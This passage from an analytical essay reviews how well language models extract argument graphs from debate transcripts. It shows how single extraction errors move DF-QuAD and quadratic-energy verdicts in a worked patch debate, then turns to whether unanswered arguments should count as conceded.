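On *Question Time*, the model found 64% of the annotators' units but only 22% of their links. Without the worked examples, it found 2% of the links. On the mystery game, it found 8% of the links. Some models failed before reaching any of the five stages. Gemma 3, a model of similar size, returned a usable graph for only 58% of the *Question Time* excerpts, even with a second try.

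### Dividing the text

The annotators marked 1,559 units in the *Question Time* excerpts. Qwen missed 569 of them and proposed 982 that matched none, so it produced about a quarter more units than the annotators. Bhargava and colleagues attribute much of the low precision to over-division, meaning the models cut the text into smaller pieces than people do.

A boundary error can affect more than one unit. Each of the model's units can match at most one of the annotators' units, and in the table above the two had to overlap by half. Suppose an extractor treats Alice's "It checks the length before copying, and the full test suite passes" as a single unit. That unit can match S1 or S2 but not both. If it matches S1, S2 is missing and Bob's objection about the tests has no unit to link to. An extractor might also divide the text too finely, splitting Bob's remark about the sender in two and drawing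 the link from the half that matches none of the annotators' units.

Scores are much lower when the boundaries have to be exactly right. In *ArgBench*, GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 0.212 at finding exact units in web discussions, and the best model trained on the same collection reached 0.270. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested a system that runs on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. It scored 0.33 for exact units on student essays, and 0.76 on 42 short arguments from a textbook, where the evaluator ignored small differences in wording. The system often kept together two sentences that the textbook's author had separated, and Pirozelli and colleagues point out that both versions could be valid.

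An exact-boundary score therefore largely measures how well a model has picked up one group's habits. A judge has little reason to care whether a unit includes the word "and", but a boundary matters when it changes the claim. If an extractor cut "which is where users reported the crash" from A1, Bob would be saying only that the tests have a gap, with no sign that the gap is important.

Discarding text that isn't argument looks easier, at least in prose written by AI. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), a model and two human annotators sorted passages into argument, editorial and structural text. On the passages the model labeled as argument, it agreed with one annotator 88% of the time and with the other 91%, while the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time.

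An extractor's instructions can also cause errors that no model could avoid. The prompt in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) sets a range of one to four units for each turn of an AI debate. If a debater made seven points in one turn, the extractor would have to drop some or combine them.

### Filling in what speakers leave unsaid

Bhargava and colleagues noticed that the units their models missed tended to be the more implicit ones, which a reader can recognise only by following the conversation. Arguments also often leave out a premise or a conclusion, and logicians call these arguments enthymemes.

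The system built by Pirozelli and colleagues tries to restore missing premises by asking the model, for each link, what else would have to be true for the reason to support the claim. One of their examples is the argument that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college does not want to lose tuition fees. The system added the premise that the teacher has to follow the college board's priorities. Two annotators rated its handling of unstated premises at 2.86 out of 3 on average, but it could not deal with arguments whose conclusion was missing.

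That is a good result, but the annotators accepted any reasonable reading, and nobody asked the original speakers what they meant. In a debate, a restored premise is a claim the debater never made. An extractor might decide that Alice's point about the length check depends on the premise that senders report the length honestly. If she was relying on some other safeguard, Bob could easily attack a premise she never relied on. A graph should at least show which claims the extractor added.

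Correct answers are also hard to establish. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) measured how well annotators agreed when looking for unstated premises and conclusions, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches that used the same guidelines, mostly because different people had worked on them. In the harder batches, annotators could agree that something was missing but not on whether it was the premise or the conclusion. A model's score against such answers would depend partly on who supplied them.

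### Linking the claims

The annotators drew 1,012 links in the *Question Time* excerpts, and Qwen missed 763 of them. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is deciding which units belong together.

Some of this loss comes from the units that the model missed. If it finds 64% of units, and finding one end of a link does not affect its chance of finding the other, it has both ends of only 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the links. It recovered 22% of the links, or about half of those it could have recovered. The same calculation gives about 40% for the Reddit conversations and 43% for the mystery game. The assumption is crude, since a model that finds a claim may well find the reply next to it, but by this estimate, dividing the text into units more accurately would help about as much as better linking.

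The precision of 0.44 also overstates performance, because it excludes links attached to a unit with no counterpart in the other graph. *Question Time* had 921 such links.

The instructions, however, probably lowered recall. The models were told to draw a link only if the text made it clear and explicit, with words such as "because" or "however", and to leave it out if they were unsure. People in conversation often reply without such words. With a less strict prompt, the models would presumably find more of the real links but also invent more false ones, and a designer would have to decide which mistake is worse for the judge.

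Links between distant sentences are also hard to find. On the longer conversations, the models mostly linked neighbouring units. Only about 8% of the links in the *Question Time* excerpts join sentences at least three apart, compared with about a quarter in the other two collections, where recall was lower. Formal debates would be harder still. If each speech had ten sentences and the debaters answered each other's points in order, every reply would be ten sentences from its target. Competitive debaters remove this problem by signposting, or saying which point they are answering, but the speakers on *Question Time* had no reason to do so.

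One can isolate the linking stage by giving the model arguments that somebody has already separated. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, did this with the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 short debates from the website Debatepedia. They removed the links from existing argument graphs and gave the numbered arguments, in order, to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. The models had to reason step by step and list every link and its type. A link counted only if both ends and the type were right. These are the average F1 scores:

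| Debate | Arguments | No example | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Debatepedia | 13 on average | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Averaged over the whole play, the scores range from 0.36 without an example to 0.59 with one. The models did best on the shortest act with an example and on the longest without one. Unlike Qwen, which drew too few links, these models drew too many. Without an example, only 26% of the links they drew in act 3 were right, while they found 48% of the real ones. Whether a model draws too many or too few links seems to depend heavily on the prompt.

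These scores may overstate how well the models would do on new debates. The play and the website are public, and Sanayei and colleagues suspect that worked examples sometimes led the models to recall text from their training. The models also received each argument as a tidy, numbered statement. Even so, the best average was 0.71, so perfectly dividing a debate into arguments would still leave many links wrong or missing.

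Another experiment suggests that models rely on the order of a conversation. Researchers asked Llama 3 70B to rank the arguments by strength and compared its ranking with one that a formula computed from the true graph. On *Twelve Angry Men*, with three examples, the correlation was 0.35. It fell to 0.17 when they shuffled the arguments but kept every link the same. This is indirect evidence about linking, because the task was ranking, but it is consistent with the models' preference for neighbouring units.

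### Labelling the links

Qwen mislabelled only 18 (7%) of the roughly 250 *Question Time* links that it paired correctly. On Reddit, it mislabelled 26 (12%) of about 220.

Most of the links are supports, which makes this result less impressive. An extractor that labelled every link in the *Question Time* excerpts as support would be wrong only about 14% of the time. On the mystery game, Qwen mislabelled 7 of the 42 links it had paired correctly, which is about the error rate expected from always answering "support". The Reddit result is more encouraging because 29% of the links there are attacks, and debates between opponents should have at least as large a share.

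*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, the newest model in these studies, on whether a given argument was for or against a thesis. It was right 91.9% of the time on arguments from debate websites, where those were the only two answers, and 78.0% of the time on a collection of online comments that also included sentences with no argument in them. The collections differ in other ways, but part of the drop probably comes from adding "no argument" as a third answer, since deciding whether a sentence bears on a thesis at all is closer to linking than to labelling.

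The models that Pietroń and colleagues tested had trouble with implicit criticism and with matching an argument to a specific claim, and their answers changed with the wording of the prompt. Asking the same question in several ways and combining the answers typically raised accuracy by two to eight percentage points. An extractor could easily use the same method.

Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, tested labelling and part of linking together. They asked models whether one argument supported the other, attacked it or did neither in 481 pairs from European Parliament debates. Without special training or examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 74% of the pairs, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68%, and the open-weight Qwen3 30B on 64%. Adding two examples lowered Qwen3's accuracy to 45%,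 although examples had greatly helped its predecessor on whole conversations. The output format may explain this difference, because a model that has to produce a whole graph needs an example of one.

### Merging repeated points

Merging has been measured least directly. The closest test here is in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, where a model and two annotators decided whether an AI-written response contained a given key point, answering "yes", "dismissed" or "no". The model agreed with each annotator more often than the annotators agreed with each other. Deciding whether two passages in a debate make the same point is a similar task, so current models may be quite good at it. A "dismissed" option would also be useful in debate, where people often repeat an opponent's point only to reject it.

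A mistaken merger can remove a link along with a claim. The system built by Pirozelli and colleagues occasionally merged a premise with the conclusion it supported, leaving a bare assertion in place of an argument. It also merges any units that serve as reasons for each other, so that the graph contains no loops. If Alice argued that the patch is safe because the tests are adequate, and that the tests are adequate because the patch is safe, the system would merge the two claims into one, and the judge would not see that her argument was circular.

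### When trained people disagree

All of these scores treat the annotators' graph as correct, although trained people often disagree about what the graph should be. In the European Parliament study, two annotators with expertise in EU politics judged each pair, choosing among only three answers. They agreed on 76.6% of the pairs, and a third expert settled the rest.

Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

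κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. If chance would produce agreement on half of the pairs, then 76.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.266 / 0.5, or about 0.53. The actual values ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that some topics were harder than others.

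Sonnet's 74% measures agreement with the final answer, while the annotators' 76.6% measures agreement between two people, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If the third annotator always sided with one of the first two, the average annotator matched the final answer on 76.6% of the pairs plus half of the remaining 23.4%, or about 88%. This estimate slightly favors the annotators, because their own votes determined the final answer, but Sonnet's 74% is still well below it.

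Errors on pairs that split the annotators also differ from errors on pairs where they agreed. If two experts read Bob's sentence differently, it is defensible for an extractor to choose the reading that differs from the reference label, whereas linking A2 to the test suite is simply a misreading. It would be more useful to score the two kinds of pair separately and to mark disputed links in the graph so that the judge can read the original words.

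How much annotators disagree depends a lot on the material. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.95 for unit boundaries and 0.68 for the relations between units in Chinese student essays. *Swiss4Arg* (2026), which uses Swiss voting brochures, reports average agreement between pairs of annotators of 0.58 for units and 0.62 for relations, with individual pairs ranging from 0.23 to 0.86 on units. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues found only moderate agreement on dialogue from *Question Time*. The essays are the only one of the three materials where annotators almost always agreed on where a claim begins and ends, which is one reason high scores on essays are weak evidence about dialogue.

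A model can also produce different graphs from the same text. Pirozelli and colleagues saw considerable variation when they reran their system, and suggest generating several graphs and choosing the most coherent.

### Models that learn the dataset

A model can score well on one collection of texts without having learned much about arguments in general. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, trained four small language models to tell sentences that contain an argument from those that do not. They used 17 collections, including student essays, medical abstracts, tweets and presidential debates. When they trained and tested on the same collection, the best scores averaged 0.79, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, 97% of the scores were below that 0.79 average and 62% were below 0.65.

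Feger and colleagues tested what the models had learned by removing words that signal an argument's structure, such as "because", "therefore" and "against", along with punctuation and other common function words. This cut each sentence by about half. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". A model that recognised arguments by their structure should have done much worse, but three of the four lost at most 0.02 on average when tested on unfamiliar collections.

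Those scores were already too low to fall much, so the results on familiar collections are more informative. On the student essays, the best score fell only from 0.78 to 0.73, so the models must have relied mostly on the topic words that remained. The clearest exception was a collection whose makers had picked out arguments by five markers, including "so", "if" and "but". The best score on it was 0.96 with the function words and no higher than 0.59 without them. Models trained on the other 16 collections scored at most 0.57 on it.

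Part of the error arises because the collections define an argument differently. Some count any claim, while others require evidence or a conclusion. Training on many collections at once and early training designed for argument each raised the average scores on unfamiliar collections, but neither brought them close to 0.79.

Larger models can have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on eight earlier collections of argument pairs. It was right on 21% of the European Parliament pairs, while random guessing among the three answers would have been right on 33%. The general-purpose models did far better without any such training. In *ArgBench*, a 22-billion-parameter model from Mistral scored 0.270 at dividing web discussions after training on that task, but 0.167 after training only on the other tasks. For a new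 debate format, a strong general model with a careful prompt therefore looks safer than a small specialist, even one that does well on essays.

### Why the scores do not line up

The results in this table run from almost zero to over 90%, mainly because the researchers asked for different things:

| Study | Material | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Student essays | Raw text, exact boundaries required | Link F1 0.004 |
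| Pirozelli and colleagues | Student essays | Units already marked | Link F1 0.23 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | *Question Time* | Raw text, half overlap required | Link precision 0.44, recall 0.22 |
| Sanayei and colleagues | *Twelve Angry Men* | Separate arguments, in order | Link F1 0.36 to 0.59 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | European Parliament | Two arguments at a time | Accuracy 74% |
| Pietroń and colleagues | Debate websites | One argument and a thesis | Accuracy 91.9% |

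The first two rows use the same system and essays but different scoring rules. The score for links rises from 0.004 to 0.23 when the system no longer has to reproduce the annotators' boundaries. Even 0.23 is poor for essays, where an older specialised system scored 0.56 from raw text. On short medical abstracts, the newer system scored higher for links, 0.52 against 0.40, but it was given the units while the older one worked from raw text.

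Accuracy on pairs is also a poor guide to the quality of a whole transcript's graph, because most pairs in a transcript are unlinked. Suppose a model wrongly labels 5% of unlinked pairs as linked. A debate with 100 units and 100 real links has 4,850 unlinked pairs, so the model would add about 240 false links. Most of the links in its graph would be wrong, even though its accuracy on pairs could still be around 95%.

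The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026. The low scores on whole conversations come from models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025, and Sanayei and colleagues mostly used models from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are more recent, but they were tested on the easier task of judging arguments that somebody had already picked out. A link recall of 0.22 is therefore a poor estimate of how a current model would do on a debate, and probably much too low.

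Debates with typed claim nodes offer an easy way to better estimate how well models extract links from prose. One could hide the links that the debaters declared, give a current model only the prose, and count how many links it recovers. The debaters will have made some mistakes, but for most links the correct answer would come from the person who made the argument.

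## How far one mistaken link moves the verdict

Some links hardly affect the verdict and others decide it, so the number of missed links is a poor guide to their effect. One can measure a link's effect by scoring the graph with a formula, changing the link and scoring the graph again. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) proposed one such formula, DF-QuAD, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. It is still one of the most popular, according to *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), and the main experiments in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) use it.

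### The DF-QuAD rule

Claims that nothing supports or attacks keep their base scores. From there the calculation works inwards to R. For each remaining claim, it combines the supporters into a single number. Two supporters with strengths *a* and *b* combine to

*a* + *b* − *ab*,

so two reasons of strength 0.5 make 0.75. A third supporter combines with that result in the same way, and the total never exceeds 1. The attackers combine separately by the same formula.

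Let *w* be the claim's base score, *p* the combined strength of its supporters and *q* that of its attackers, with 0 for either if there are none. The claim's final strength is

*w* + (1 − *w*)(*p* − *q*) if *p* > *q*, and

*w* − *w*(*q* − *p*) otherwise.

Net support moves the claim part of the way from its base score to 1, and net attack moves it part of the way to 0. With a base score of 0.5, both lines reduce to 0.5 + 0.5(*p* − *q*).

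Suppose every claim in the patch debate has a base score of 0.5. The claims below R then have these strengths:

```
A3  nothing bears on it                      0.5
D1  attacked by A3    0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5      = 0.25
A1  attacked by D1    0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25     = 0.375
S2  attacked by A1    0.5 − 0.5 × 0.375    = 0.3125
A2  nothing bears on it                      0.5
S1  attacked by A2    0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5      = 0.25
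```

R's two supporters combine to 0.25 + 0.3125 − 0.25 × 0.3125 = 0.484, and R has no attackers, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.484 = 0.742. If the judge approves the patch whenever R is above 0.5, Alice wins comfortably. A policy debate judge would probably have voted for Bob, so the formula and the flow give different verdicts even though the graph has no mistakes.

### Moving one objection

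If the extractor misses the link from A2, S1 stays at 0.5, the supporters combine to 0.5 + 0.3125 − 0.156 = 0.656, and R rises to 0.828. Alice's lead grows, but the verdict doesn't change because she was already winning.

If the extractor instead attaches A2 directly to R, the supporters still combine to 0.656, but R now has an attacker of strength 0.5. The difference is 0.156, so R falls to 0.578 and Alice only just wins.

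The placement matters more if the judge treats A2 as conceded and gives it a strength of 1. As an attack on S1, A2 reduces S1 to 0, which leaves S2 as R's only effective supporter, and R is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3125 = 0.656. As an attack on R, A2 outweighs the supporters by 1 − 0.656 = 0.344, so R is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.344 = 0.328 and Bob wins. The winner changes only because A2 has a different target, since the debate text and the concession are the same in both cases.

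Bob could not have won in the original graph, however good his objections were. Both attack Alice's reasons rather than R, so *q* is 0 at R and the formula can only add to the base score. If Bob completely defeated S1 and S2, R would return to 0.5. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about graphs whose links have weights between 0 and 1. For the patch graph, it means that reweighting the existing links can put R anywhere from 0.5 to 0.875, but no lower.

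This is reasonable if the base score represents what the judge believed before the debate, since refuting a bad argument for a claim does not make the claim false. But in that case, 0.5 is a strange starting point for a patch that nobody has shown to be safe. If R starts at 0.2, to reflect a presumption against changing the program, the intended graph gives R a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.484 = 0.59, and Alice still wins. Conceding A2 as an attack on S1 now lowers R to 0.45. Attaching A2 to R lowers it to 0.325 without any concession. The choice of R's base score therefore determines which extraction errors can change the winner.

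The formula matters too. Yin and colleagues also describe the quadratic energy rule, which adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. If the result is *x*, the claim moves a fraction *x*²/(1 + *x*²) of the way from its base score towards 1 or 0, so small differences have little effect. With every base score back at 0.5, R scores as follows:

| Target of A2 | Strength of A2 | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
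|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (the intended graph) | 0.5 | 0.742 | 0.702 |
| None (link missed) | 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.730 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.575 |
| Both S1 and R | 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.547 |
| S1 | 1 | 0.656 | 0.655 |
| R | 1 | 0.328 | 0.497 |

The two rules mostly agree, but if A2 attacks both S1 and R, Bob narrowly wins under one and Alice under the other. Under quadratic energy, even a conceded objection to R gives Bob only a narrow win. A verdict this close reflects the formula more than the patch.

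DF-QuAD was designed to fix a problem with an older rule, QuAD, which Sanayei and colleagues used to rank the arguments in *Twelve Angry Men*. When a claim has both attackers and supporters, QuAD averages a score based on the attackers and a score based on the supporters. As Rago and colleagues point out, one very weak supporter can therefore make the result jump. For example, both rules give 0 to a claim with a base score of 0.5 and a single attacker of strength 1. If an extractor then mistakenly adds a supporter of strength 0.01, QuAD raises the claim to about 0.25, while DF-QuAD raises it to 0.005. An automatic extractor will add some weak links by mistake, so DF-QuAD is safer.

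Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that one attacker of strength 1 brings the combined attack to 1, whatever the other attackers are. So once the judge treats one objection to a claim as conceded (strength 1), further objections to that claim don't change the score.

### Distance and repetition

Removing each link from the intended graph in turn shows how much R depends on it:

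| Link removed | R under DF-QuAD | Change |
|---|---|---|
| S2 supports R | 0.625 | −0.117 |
| S1 supports R | 0.656 | −0.086 |
| A2 attacks S1 | 0.828 | +0.086 |
| A1 attacks S2 | 0.813 | +0.070 |
| D1 attacks A1 | 0.719 | −0.023 |
| A3 attacks D1 | 0.766 | +0.023 |

Links far from R matter less, because a base score of 0.5 at least halves an effect at each step towards R. This limits the damage from an error deep in the graph, but also the effect of a good rebuttal there. If Bob's last speech had contained the decisive point of the debate, it would hardly have changed R's score.

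Some other errors do more harm than a missing link. If the extractor finds the link from A2 to S1 but labels it as support, R rises to 0.914. Failing to merge a repeated point is nearly as bad. If Alice mentions the length check again in her third speech and the extractor creates a second copy of S1 with no attack on it, R rises to 0.871, higher than it would be if the extractor had lost Bob's objection altogether.

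Distance and repetition both caused problems in a larger test on real discussions. *Have You Been Convinced?* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) used 384 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Language models extracted a graph from each thread, and a formula similar in spirit to DF-QuAD scored the original opinion. The researchers checked whether a large change in that score predicted that the poster had announced a change of mind.

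The graph's score barely predicted whether the poster changed their mind. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best setting scored 0.56, while a simple statistical model using only four counts and ratios, such as the number of direct attacks on the opinion, scored 0.59. Bhargava and colleagues found that supports often outweighed the attacks, and that attacks at the end of long chains had little effect on the opinion's score. Tripling the weight of every attack made little difference. Bad graphs or a bad formula could explain the result, and a poster may change their mind for a poor reason. Even so, it is a reason not to read much into the score of a long, automatically extracted graph.

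### When a summary loses the opposition

An extractor that mostly misses attacks will shift the balance of a debate, while one that misses supports and attacks equally often may leave it roughly intact. The study of European Parliament debates by Cunningham and colleagues shows how such an imbalance can affect a score, though it examines summaries rather than extraction errors. They scored each provision of a proposed resolution with DF-QuAD, once from a graph of the debate and once from a graph of an AI-written summary. Provisions started at 0.5 and the speakers' arguments at 0.2.

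Across two debates and two summarising models, only 19% to 53% of provisions stayed on the same side of 0.5. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave all four summaries scores between 0.82 and 0.84, so it did not reflect the differences in their arguments.

One provision asked the EU to continue its Better Regulation programme. It scored 0.47 in the debate, indicating slight net opposition, but 0.89 in Claude Haiku's summary, whose graph had three arguments for the provision and one against. Claude Sonnet's summary kept more of the opposition, with five arguments for and six against, and the provision scored 0.54. Cunningham and colleagues blame the distortion on the missing opposing arguments.

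That is probably only part of the explanation. Three supporters of strength 0.2 combine to 0.488, and subtracting one attacker of 0.2 leaves 0.288, which would put the provision at 0.64. For it to reach 0.89, other sentences in the summary must have strengthened those supporters. The researchers let each argument in the debate link only to earlier arguments, but allowed links in both directions in the summaries. Some of the difference may therefore come from how they built the graphs.

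The figure of 19% to 53% also includes some trivial changes. Many provisions scored almost exactly 0.5 in the debate, and one that moved from 0.47 to 0.54 counts as having switched sides. A fairer test is whether the score stayed within 0.1 of the original. By that standard, Sonnet's summaries preserved 52% and 40% of provisions, while Haiku's preserved 30% and none. So the summaries did distort the scores, and the distortion was much worse with Haiku, the weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues also rescored everything with the speakers' arguments starting at 0.15 and 0.25 instead of 0.2. This changed the share of provisions that stayed on the same side by at most seven percentage points, so the finding does not depend on the choice of starting score within that range.

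Anyone who shortens a debate before judging it takes the same risk, whether by merging nodes, limiting claims per speech or taking brief notes. Counting the attacks before and after the shortening would be worthwhile.

### Agreement on attacks, disagreement on rankings

If a verdict can depend on one link, it matters whether different judges would draw the same links. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 300 AI-written debates. Each model first read each whole debate and ranked its arguments from strongest to weakest. Two models typically disagreed on the order of about a third of argument pairs, compared with half for random rankings.

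Each model then answered a narrower question by rating, from 0 to 1, how strongly each argument attacked each of the others. A formula turned these ratings into a ranking by lowering an argument's score for each attack on it and raising the score for each attack on its attackers. Disagreement fell to 19% of pairs. In a debate about police searches, models that ranked the arguments directly placed one argument anywhere from 5th to 20th. With the formula, five models placed it first and the other placed it second.

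Telling the models to rank arguments by how well they withstood attack did not have the same effect. In the turn-by-turn debates, agreement between their direct rankings fell almost to chance. The improvement therefore came from breaking the question into small pieces. The formula probably contributed little, because its rankings closely followed the total amount of attack each argument received.

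The models agreed less about which attacks belong in a graph. In one debate, when Misra and colleagues kept only the attacks that scored above 0.6, the six models produced visibly different graphs. They agreed on which attacks were relatively strong but not on where to set the cutoff. This is a good reason to keep a weight on each link instead of just including or omitting it.

The researchers also checked the attack scores against a debate website where editors pair each point with a counterpoint. The intended counterpoint scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.38 for other arguments on the page. The intended counterpoint was the highest-scoring attacker for only 23% of points, but it was in the top five for 67%. Some of the other arguments may well have been good objections, so the 23% figure probably understates how well the models did.

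The resulting scores did not predict which side people found more convincing. In 5,717 online debates with human votes, the side with the higher score won 49.3% of the time.

Misra and colleagues take this to confirm that the formula measures how well an argument survives the attacks actually made on it, rather than how persuasive it is. Supporters of graphs can add that human votes are a poor target, since jargon and speaking order sway people. A sceptic would answer that six models can agree and all be wrong. The scores don't match human opinion, and nobody has tested them on questions with known answers.

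The sceptic's case is stronger, although the test on human votes was weak. For those debates, an older and much smaller model scored the attacks by looking for contradictions, so the graphs may have been poor. The experiment supports asking models small questions about pairs of arguments, but not letting the resulting score decide a debate.

### Checking the links that matter

An auditor with limited time should start with the links that could change the verdict. Yin and colleagues find them by slightly changing the weight of one link at a time and recomputing the score, or by setting the weight to zero to remove the link, as in the small example in the table above. This takes little computing even for a large graph. If each node and link records the passage it came from, the auditor can then read the passages for the few that matter most.

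Removing links one at a time can miss errors that hide each other. Suppose an extractor wrongly attaches two conceded objections to S1. Removing either link alone leaves S1 at 0, so both look harmless. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) describes an alternative, based on Shapley values, that averages an argument's effect over many smaller versions of the graph. For a short debate, removing suspicious links in pairs is easier.

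Another check is whether any combination of the doubtful links would change the outcome. The terms for this come from research on incomplete argumentation frameworks, which are graphs with some uncertain parts. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) explains that a claim is possibly accepted if it wins in at least one way of settling the uncertain parts, and necessarily accepted if it wins in all of them. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) calls a result stable if it stays the same however those parts are settled.

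Ten doubtful links give 1,024 possible graphs, but in a tree like the patch graph, the auditor can find the range of R by checking only two. Yin and colleagues show that each link in a tree can only raise R or only lower it, depending on whether the path from the link to R contains an odd or even number of attacks. Keeping the doubtful links that raise R and dropping those that lower it gives the highest value, and doing the reverse gives the lowest. If the links from A2 to S1 and from D1 to A1 are both in doubt, R lies between 0.719 and 0.828, and Alice wins either way. This shortcut can fail when a claim reaches R by several routes, which often happens after an extractor merges repeated points.

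Alice's win looks secure only because this test leaves out the case where A2 might belong on R. An auditor should therefore try moving a doubtful link to other plausible targets as well as removing it.

A second extraction helps identify doubtful links. Bhargava and colleagues ran their model twice on each set of possible links and used a third run to break ties. This catches random slips, but a model that misunderstands a kind of reply will probably misunderstand it both times. A different model with a different prompt would be a better test. The model's own confidence can also be used. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) counts a link as an attack only if the model's probability for "attack" exceeds its combined probability for the other two answers by a set margin. Debating a disputed link, as Baba and Chudziak did, takes more computation and is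 best saved for links that affect the verdict.

If the verdict still depends on one link, the judge should go back to the prose. Han and colleagues do this in one of their systems, which leaves uncertain links out of the graph and gives the final model all the original evidence along with the graph's result. In the patch debate, the judge would reread Bob's sentence: "The sender also supplies the length being checked, so it can be false." Bob says here that the check is unreliable, but not that the program will crash, so A2 belongs on S1. If he had described how a false length leads to a crash, as he did in the longer version with a prose body, the judge could fairly attach A2 to R too.

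A score that seems wrong can also be a sign that the graph is missing something. Rago and colleagues suggest using such mismatches to recommend changes to the graph. A judge surprised by Alice's 0.742 might realise that the graph contains no claim about what a false length would do. But she should be careful about adding one, because Bob never made that argument. A judge can also easily adjust a graph until it gives the answer she wants. In tests on random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, Yin and colleagues' program always found link weights that produced the requested score, which was halfway between the lowest and highest possible. A judge who changes a link should have to cite the words in the transcript that justify the change.

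## Whether an unanswered argument should count as conceded

Treating A2 as conceded can change who wins the patch debate, so the judge needs a good reason to count Alice's silence against her. The usual reason is that the convention makes the two sides answer each other's arguments. Without a penalty for silence, Alice could skip Bob's hardest objection and spend her speech on an easier one, and the judge would never hear her best reply to the hardest.

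The convention also keeps the judge's opinions out of the decision. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for tournament judges, asks them to treat a dropped argument as valid even if they disagree with it, because it was the other team's job to point out the mistake. Students don't choose their topic or side, so a judge who followed her own views would often punish them for positions they had to defend. The convention makes decisions easier to predict too, because debaters can see from their notes which arguments they still have to answer.

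Some debaters defend the convention because a late answer may leave the opponent no chance to reply. One reader made this point in the comments on *LD mailbag* (Anderson, 2011), a post about Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format. That is a good reason to ignore late answers, but it does not show that the unanswered argument is true. The Christian debate league NCFCA separates the two questions in its *Debate Judge Prep Information*. Its judges set aside late arguments, but a debater does not necessarily lose for ignoring a lesser argument.

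For a judge who wants the truth, the best defence of the convention is that silence can be evidence.

### What silence is worth as evidence

If A2 had a good answer, a capable opponent would probably have given it. How much Alice's silence tells the judge depends on how often debaters leave true and false claims unanswered. Let π be the judge's probability that a claim is true before the other side has its turn, *a* the share of true claims that opponents leave unanswered, and *b* the share of false ones. After a silence, the judge's probability should be

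π*a* / (π*a* + (1 − π)*b*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge starts at even odds on whether a claim is true, and that opponents leave 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones unanswered. If the claim goes unanswered, her probability that it is true rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. If the debate is so crowded that opponents leave half of the false claims unanswered, it rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) = 0.64. If opponents left true and false claims unanswered equally often, her probability would stay at 0.50.

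How much a judge should believe an unanswered claim also depends on how likely she thought it was beforehand. Even with the more favourable figures, a claim she thought 1% likely rises to only about 8% when it goes unanswered, but under the convention she would treat it as certain.

Silence is good evidence of concession only if the opponent noticed the argument, had room to answer it and was free to choose what to answer. Debaters often lack that room. NSDA's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026) gives the affirmative in Lincoln-Douglas debate four minutes to answer a seven-minute speech. A coach writing for Ethos Debate recalls making two main arguments, two applications and about eight direct responses in a 2019 quarterfinal, which his opponent condensed into three points. Answering twelve points separately in four minutes would leave 20 seconds for each and no time for anything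 else. The coach advises treating an unanswered point as extra support for a case, not as proof on its own.

Debaters' freedom to choose which arguments to answer matters because a debate's rules may send both sides to a particular question. Silence about other questions then shows only that they followed the rules. But even a debater who is free to choose will first answer the arguments that could lose her the debate, and may ignore a false one that seems harmless. Silence is therefore better evidence about a decisive argument than about a minor one. Bob never said that a false length could crash the program, so Alice may have thought A2 was not worth answering.

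### Fragments and trivial objections

Bryce Piotrowski, who directs a school debate programme, attacks the convention in *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* (2026), an essay for the National Debate Coaches Association. He imagines a round of Public Forum, a two-on-two format, in which one team claims without evidence that large data centres use enough water to destroy the environment and cause extinction. It adds that extinction outweighs everything else. The other team is winning the rest of the debate but never answers this argument. A judge who followed the convention strictly would have to vote for the first team.

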